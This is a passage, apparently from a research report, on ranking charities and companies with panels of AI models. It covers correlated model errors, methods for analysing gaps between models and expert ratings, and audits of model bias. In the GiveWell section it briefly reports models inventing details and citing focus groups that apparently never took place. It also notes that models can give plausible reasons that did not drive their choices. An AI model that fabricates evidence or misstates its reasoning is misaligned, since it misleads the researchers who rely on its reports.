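Averaging several models doesn't always beat using the best one. In Kohli's study, the majority vote did no better than the best single model, and in the Swedish grant study, averaging across models seemed to help only slightly. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested automatic checks of product information for online shops, a panel of 21 model-prompt combinations outperformed each of its members. One bad member can make a small panel less accurate, and Kohli's panel became 1.3 percentage points more accurate without Gemini 2.5 Pro. A researcher can identify the best model only by comparing the models with a trusted rating, so an average is a reasonable choice for entities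 that nobody has rated, because it protects against picking a poor model.

Disagreement among models can also help show which answers to check. Kohli's nine models were right 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous, but the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one model disagreed. A researcher with a limited budget for expert reviews could start with the charities whose ranks vary most between models. Including some unanimous cases would also be wise, since about one in 11 of Kohli's was wrong.

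The results for earnings calls are less encouraging. Boustanifar and Mansouri found no clear link between models' disagreement about a call and later disagreement among analysts, errors in analysts' forecasts, trading volume or swings in the share price. The models' stated confidence didn't help either, since pairs of models agreed slightly less when both reported high confidence. Disagreement in this study seems to come largely from differences between the models. For example, when managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs on a call, OpenAI's model and Alibaba's Qwen both mentioned the tariffs, but OpenAI's model scored the political risk at 0.75 and Qwen scored it at 0.

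These findings are compatible with Kohli's, because a case can be difficult for models but not for people. But they mean that a researcher shouldn't assume experts would disagree about a charity just because models do.

### Choosing a more varied panel

Using models from different developers makes errors somewhat more varied, but the errors still overlap. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between versions from the same family of models and at 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The 21 combinations were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Kohli found a smaller difference, with correlations of about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers, and Claude and Gemini were the closest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the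 seven developers, the effective number of votes fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why using different models can do little to reduce the mistakes that matter most. They tested 15 open models on true and false claims and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. In one of their main tests, they read the models' verdicts from internal activity rather than written answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different method of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly.

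The reason is that joint mistakes depend on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation. If two models each accept a proportion *p* of false claims, the proportion that both accept is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose two models each make mistakes in 20% of cases (*p*) and the correlation between their mistakes (ρ) is 0.36. Both are then wrong in 9.8% of cases. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering *p* to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Replacing an accurate model with a less accurate one for the sake of variety can therefore make the panel worse.

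Measuring models' accuracy and how much their errors correlate is better than relying on developers' names. The researcher can test candidate models on entities that already have trusted ratings, then choose a few accurate ones whose errors correlate least. This requires many entities. Kohli's estimates stabilised only at about 200 items, far more than the number of charities with good cost-effectiveness estimates. If possible, the ratings should also be newer than the models' training cutoffs, because models that have memorised the ratings will seem to make few errors of any kind.

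Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that requires no ratings. To adapt it to charities, a researcher would ask each model whether charity A saves more lives per dollar than charity B, and separately whether B saves more than A. Unless the charities are equally effective, one of these claims is false, so two models that answer yes to both questions have accepted the same false claim. The share of such cases gives a minimum for how often both models make the same error. The true figure may be much higher, because the check misses every case in which both models consistently rate the less effective charity higher.

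Adding a different source of evidence may help more than adding another model. The panel could include a simple formula based on the charities' accounts and a human expert who hasn't seen the models' answers. Suppose three models together count as 1.2 votes. Adding a human who is as accurate as one of the models, and whose errors are unrelated to theirs, would raise the total to about 1.9, which no number of additional models with the same correlation could do.

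## Interpreting disagreements

Even when a model and the experts agree well overall, they will rank some charities very differently. The cause may be the model, the experts or the question, and a researcher can often find out which.

### A procedure for analysing gaps

The researcher first subtracts each charity's model rank from its expert rank. In the eight-charity example, the difference is +2 for A, D, E and H, which the model ranks two places higher than the experts do, and −2 for B, C, F and G.

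An entity's place in the experts' list affects its gap. The experts put H last, so the model can only match them or rank it higher. The reverse is true of C, which they put first. On a long list, random error alone will make the lowest-rated entities look over-ranked and the highest-rated ones under-ranked, an effect called *regression to the mean*. To allow for it, the researcher can fit a straight line that predicts the model rank from the expert rank, and measure gaps from that line. The line predicts a rank of 6.7 for H, which the model ranks 6th, so the gap is only 0.7 places. It predicts 3.6 for A, which the model ranks 1st, so the gap is 2.6. The same four charities still rank too high, but A and D need explaining much more than H does.

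The next question is whether each gap is real. The largest gaps on any list are partly due to luck, so on average they will shrink when the researcher asks the model again. To avoid overstating them, the researcher can pick the gaps using half of the model's answers and measure them using the other half. Each half should include several wordings of the question. Expert ratings also have error, so a gap of ten places means little if the experts' scores for the charities in between differ by less than the margin of error.

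The researcher then looks for traits that the over-ranked entities share. Fame doesn't explain the over-ranking here, because the prominence ranks of A, D, E and H are 1, 4, 5 and 8, which average 4.5, the same as the average for the other four charities. Suppose that A, D, E and H all have head offices in the United States and the others don't. There are 70 ways to choose four charities from eight, so a trait that four charities hold at random would have a 1 in 70 chance of matching this split exactly.

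That sounds convincing if the researcher had the trait in mind from the start. But someone who tried twenty unrelated traits, each held by four of the charities, would have about a 25% chance of finding one that fits exactly. If a trait shared by the four under-ranked charities would also have counted, the chance rises to 44%. The researcher should therefore record how many traits they tried and treat any match as a guess to test on other charities.

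For that test, the researcher could find 20 new pairs of charities, each matching an American charity with one from elsewhere that has the same expert rating. If the location of the head office makes no difference, the model should rank the American charity higher in about ten pairs, and in 15 or more only about 2% of the time. A count of 15 or more would show that the pattern extends beyond the original eight, though the cause could still be something that goes along with an American head office, such as a better website.

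Finally, the researcher checks individual cases against trials, accounts, test results or later outcomes. Asking the model for its reasons can provide leads, but these need checking too, since a model can give plausible reasons that didn't influence its choice. It also helps to examine some charities that the model and the experts rate similarly, ideally without knowing which charities those are, because anyone who looks hard enough for a fault in an expert rating will probably find one.

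### Six possible causes

| Cause | How it shows itself | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model answered another question | Whole groups of entities move when the wording changes | Put the rater's own definition in the question |
| Its information is old or wrong | Its ranking fits an earlier version of the rating, or it gives false facts | Supply the current facts |
| It follows prominence | It over-ranks entities that are more famous than others with the same expert rating | Put a famous name on an obscure entity's record |
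| It favours a country, sector or political side | The over-ranked entities share a label, even among entities with equal ratings | Swap names between matched entities |
| It weighs values differently | It agrees with the experts about the facts, but ranks one type of benefit higher | Supply the experts' weights |
| The expert rating is wrong | Primary evidence or later outcomes fit the model's order better | Have other experts rate the entity without seeing either ranking |

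Checking the causes in roughly this order makes sense because the first few checks need little more than a new prompt, while the last may need months of expert work. The chatbots that neglected farmed animals when asked how to help animals may have been answering a different question from the one Animal Charity Evaluators asks. Gemini's mistake about the Lexus GX was a case of wrong information, and a model that still ranks vitamin A supplements above New Incentives may be using old information.

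Differences in values are easy to mistake for errors of fact. Suppose $1 million spent on programme P prevents the deaths of 200 young children, and the same amount spent on programme Q doubles 20,000 people's consumption for a year. If doubling one person's consumption for a year is worth one unit, GiveWell's value for preventing a young child's death is 116 units. P is then worth 23,200 units and Q 20,000, so P ranks higher. A model's ranking based on the same facts will put Q higher if it gives preventing a child's death a weight below 100 units, as GiveWell's own weights from early 2019 would have done. To detect this, the researcher can ask the model to estimate the deaths and the consumption separately, then apply GiveWell's weights to those estimates. If P now ranks higher, the disagreement was about values.

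A disagreement can also have several causes at once. A model may favour American companies because people write more about them in English, in which case the preference would be an effect of prominence. Or the model may know more about those companies and judge them more accurately.

### Companies from rich countries and unpopular industries

Earlier tests found that models' biases about shares varied with sector and company size. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) ran the largest audit of such biases in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They wrote thousands of sentences with a blank for a name, filled in the names of politicians, countries or companies, and asked 16 models to label each sentence. One sentence reported that customers kept finding defects in a company's main products, and the model had to rate the products' quality. The company's name should have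 made no difference, because the sentence already contained the answer.

The company part covered 1,200 companies and four tasks: financial risk, breaches of regulations, product quality and the general tone of the sentence. Across three languages and four prompt formats, the whole audit produced 1.9 billion data points.

For each sentence, Elbouanani and colleagues measured how far each company's score was from the average for all companies, in units of the spread between companies' scores. Google had the highest average, at +0.82, followed by Microsoft at +0.69. PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, had the lowest, at −0.59. Western companies averaged +0.045 and those from the Global South −0.023. Defence, pharmaceutical and property companies averaged −0.044, while retailers averaged +0.054.

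The differences between groups are much smaller than those between individual companies, but they are still noticeable because most companies score close to zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average Western company scored higher than about 72% of companies from the Global South.

These scores measure shifts in units of the spread between names, so a tiny shift can produce a high score on a sentence that the model labels almost the same way for every company. The scores don't show how often a name changed a model's answer. The audit is therefore better evidence of which way models lean than of how much those leanings matter in practice.

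The leanings also depended on the question. Financial companies scored above average on product quality (+0.103) but below average on breaches of regulations (−0.139). Companies in farming and natural resources showed the opposite pattern. To find out whether a leaning explains a gap with credit ratings, a researcher should therefore measure the leaning with a question about repaying debt.

Asking in Chinese or Russian weakened the leanings without reversing them, and larger models had stronger leanings than smaller ones. The audit left out GPT and Gemini because testing them on this scale would have cost too much, so it doesn't cover the chatbots that most people use. The invented sentences seem to be a reasonable substitute for real ones. Company scores from the invented sentences and from financial news correlated at 0.94 in English for one Llama model and at 0.80 for the version trained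 to follow instructions.

Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may partly reflect knowledge about the world. TEPCO, the Japanese electricity company that ran the Fukushima nuclear plant, had one of the lowest scores. A model that marks TEPCO down when the sentence contains only good news is making a mistake, but the same association would help it rank electricity companies by safety record. The audit can suggest which companies a model may under-rank, but not whether the experts' ranks for them are right.

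### American brands, universities and cities

In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) used realistic questions instead of invented sentences. Their method, ChoiceEval, generates questions that different types of customer might ask, such as bargain hunters or people worried about the environment, and extracts the first five recommendations from each answer. They put 2,070 questions on ten topics to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The table shows each model's ratio of American to European recommendations, averaged across customer types.

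| Topic | Gemini | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Hotel chains | 5.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Running shoes | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Universities | 11.7 | 8.6 | 13.2 |
| Cities for a weekend away | 47.5 | 5.5 | 0.4 |

These ratios need an outside standard, because a model that recommended only the best options wouldn't necessarily choose equal numbers from each continent. GPT's ratio for laptops was over 140, but few well-known laptop makers are European. Rienecker and colleagues made some comparisons with outside figures, of varying quality. The top ten of the QS university rankings for 2025 had five European universities and four American ones, so the models' strong preference for American universities clearly conflicts with that ranking. Other university rankings use different criteria and might fit the models better.

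The standard for running shoes is weaker because it is a list of the largest footwear companies, which measures size rather than the quality of running shoes. The standard for weekend trips is a list of the cities that attract the most international visitors, eight of which are in Asia. People usually take weekend trips fairly close to home, so this list doesn't answer the question.

Some of the leaning toward American options may come from an assumption that the user is American. The researchers asked in English from Sweden, starting a new chat for each question and giving no background about the user. Gemini named Verizon in 88% of its answers about phone and internet services, and DeepSeek in 86%, although Verizon's home customers are in the United States. Gemini's ten most recommended cities for a weekend away were all American. The models seem to have assumed an American user, in which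 case they answered a different question from the one asked. A researcher could test this by adding "I live in Stockholm" to each prompt. If most of the American options disappear, the models had wrongly assumed the user was American, but if they remain for universities and running shoes, a real preference is more likely.

A developer's home country doesn't fully explain the leaning. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, favoured American universities over European ones more than the American models did. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) also found a mixed pattern in models' ratings of world leaders. DeepSeek favoured Western leaders but rated Xi Jinping higher than other models did, especially in Chinese.

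Repeating the questions would not have removed the models' leanings. Their rankings of laptops, the only topic for which Rienecker and colleagues give full figures, correlated at 0.95 or more between runs. All three models are now old, though, and current ones may have different leanings.

### Think tanks and political sides

A political leaning is harder to establish, because people disagree about which outside rating to trust. Pinto, Gailes and Chew (2025), in *AI Models Rate ‘Right’ Think Tanks Lower in Terms of Morality*, asked five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek to rate 26 American think tanks on 12 criteria. Their employer, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), is a right-leaning think tank. AllSides' guide to political leanings in the media rates it "Lean Right", with low or initial confidence (*American Enterprise Institute*). AEI also had a direct stake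 in the result, because it was one of the 26 think tanks rated, according to the Media Research Center (2025), a conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as bias in AI.

*AI Models Rate ‘Right’ Think Tanks Lower in Terms of Morality* reports average scores of 3.9 out of 5 for centre-left think tanks, 3.4 for both left and centre-right ones, and 2.8 for right ones. The gap between centre-left and right think tanks was 1.4 points for research quality (4.4 against 3.0) and 1.6 for objectivity (3.4 against 1.8).

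The headline gap is the 1.1 points between centre-left and right-wing think tanks. Centre-left think tanks scored 0.5 points higher than centre-right ones, which suggests a leaning to the left. But the models also preferred think tanks near the centre, scoring the centre-right 0.6 points higher than the right and the centre-left 0.5 points higher than the left. About half of the headline gap therefore comes from this preference for moderates.

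Pinto and colleagues infer from the close agreement between the five models that the bias comes from the models' underlying behaviour rather than from particular companies. The agreement suggests a shared cause, but that cause could be accurate information about the think tanks. In a one-sentence blog post, *Sometimes, it's right on front of your eyes*, the New York University law professor Shaviro (2025) objects that Pinto and colleagues "failed to apply Occam's Razor". Shaviro presumably means that the simplest explanation is that right-wing think tanks do worse research, but gives no evidence for this either.

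To settle the question, a researcher would need a measure of research quality that doesn't depend on reputation. They could draw reports on similar topics at random from each think tank and remove the names. Reviewers with different politics would then check the data, methods and conclusions using the same scoring guide. If the models still rated right-leaning think tanks lower than left-leaning ones with equal review scores, that would be good evidence of bias. If the difference disappeared, the models' ratings would be tracking quality. Reviewers could often guess a report's politics from its conclusions, so the researcher should publish the scores from left-leaning and right-leaning reviewers separately.

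Swapping the names on reports would be cheaper than reviewing the quality of the research. It would show whether a model marks down a report for coming from a conservative institute, but not whether that institute's reports are usually worse. Reviews of research quality also wouldn't help much with the models' ratings of "moral integrity", because there is no obvious outside standard to check those ratings against.

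*Ranking Think Tanks in Education Policy* (2025), from CEEP, a research centre at Indiana University, scores organisations separately on influence and expertise, but only in education policy. Conservative and centre-right groups make up more than half of the most influential organisations, while the top of the expertise ranking is more mixed. AEI ranks high on both. CEEP also reports that liberal-leaning groups often have more expertise. Expertise doesn't guarantee that a given report is good, and a think tank that is strong on education may be weak on tax policy.

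News outlets provide a better test, because professional raters have assessed thousands of them. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, showed three models the homepages of 2,302 outlets and compared the models' verdicts with those of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The models correctly identified 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse on reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini wrongly called 33% of them unreliable. All three models made this mistake much more often with right-leaning outlets than with centrist or left-leaning ones.

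This is stronger evidence of a political leaning than AEI's study, because the outlets compared here had all passed the same outside test. However, right-leaning outlets may have passed by a smaller margin, and outlets close to the passing score are easier to misjudge. Comparing outlets with the same exact score would deal with that. NewsGuard could also be biased. But if it were too strict with right-leaning outlets, the ones that passed should be especially reliable, and the models' mistakes about them would be worse than they look.

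The models may have been reacting to political language. When Loru and colleagues asked which words on each homepage had determined the verdict, "Trump" and "Biden" were among the most common for outlets the models rated unreliable, while "local news" was common for reliable ones. A model may rate a homepage full of national politics as unreliable regardless of the quality of the reporting.

These models date from 2024, but *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which many models still leaned to one side on controversial questions. ChatGPT mostly gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave arguments from both sides. The test covered arguments rather than ratings, so it doesn't show whether current models would still rate right-wing think tanks lower.

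### When the model may be right

Experts also make mistakes, and a model is most likely to catch them where it has relevant information that the experts did not use. GiveWell used to take most of its figures on disease deaths from one source. GiveWell reports that its staff later compared that source with others and found that it had greatly underestimated malaria in Chad. GiveWell then directed more than $29 million in new funding to malaria programmes there. In the Nigerian state of Anambra, the staff found that the figures were too high, and GiveWell did not renew a $20 million mosquito-net campaign. A model that had read the other sources could in principle have ranked Chad higher and Anambra lower than GiveWell did, though there is no record of a model doing so.

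GiveWell has since asked models to look for mistakes in its work. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes how staff gave Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro background material on six types of programme and asked for at least 15 criticisms of each. About 15% of the criticisms were useful. GiveWell's informal impression was that the share had risen to around 30% by December 2025, mainly because the models made up fewer details.

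The best of these criticisms concerned treatment for malnourished children. GiveWell's estimate relied on weighing children before and after treatment. Children's weight varies from day to day, and programmes admit them when they are at their lightest, so some would gain weight even without treatment, which is another example of regression to the mean. GiveWell agreed that it had probably overestimated the effect on weight, though it may also have left out other benefits, such as antibiotics and referrals to doctors.

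That seems to be the closest thing on record to a successful dissent by a model, but it wasn't about a ranking. The staff had asked for criticism, and GiveWell accepted the argument without any later outcome to confirm it. Other criticisms combined a reasonable point with false evidence. One was that free chlorine dispensers might discourage local officials from investing in piped water, but the focus groups cited as evidence, in Kenya and Malawi, apparently never took place. A researcher should therefore judge a model's objection separately from the evidence cited for it.

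Some of the useful criticisms were points GiveWell already had in mind but had left out of the material it supplied. GiveWell treats these as a sign that the models can find real problems. The models could also have learned these criticisms from their training text, if GiveWell or someone else had raised them in public.

Phillips, a GiveWell researcher, reports that the method works best where other people have published a lot of research but GiveWell has done little, as with syphilis treatment. It worked poorly for malaria nets, which GiveWell knows well, and for malaria vaccines, which had less published research. This suggests that a model's disagreement with GiveWell about nets is probably the model's mistake, but its disagreement with a rater who spent little time on a well-studied programme is worth investigating. Disagreement is also worth investigating when the rater has a reason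 to be lenient, as credit rating agencies do.

There seems to be no published case in which a model ranked a named charity, company or product differently from expert raters and later evidence proved the model right. For companies, the nearest evidence is Wu and colleagues' credit test, in which the model's output in effect disagreed with some ratings before Standard and Poor's lowered them. But that result is an average over many companies and doesn't document any single case.

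A single disagreement in which the model turns out to be right would not prove much. A model that disagrees with hundreds of ratings will be right about some of them by luck, and people are more likely to report those cases than the failures. A proper test would record all of the model's large disagreements before the outcomes are known, then count how often the model was right.

Suppose a researcher records the 20 largest gaps between a model's ratings and the experts', and over the next two years the experts revise six of those ratings, five of them in the model's direction. Tossing a coin would do at least that well about 11% of the time. Even a better score might not show insight, because extreme ratings tend to move towards the average when experts revise them. The model's largest disagreements will mostly be in that direction too, since it can only rank the top charities lower and the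 bottom ones higher. The model should therefore have to beat a forecast that every rating will move towards the average.
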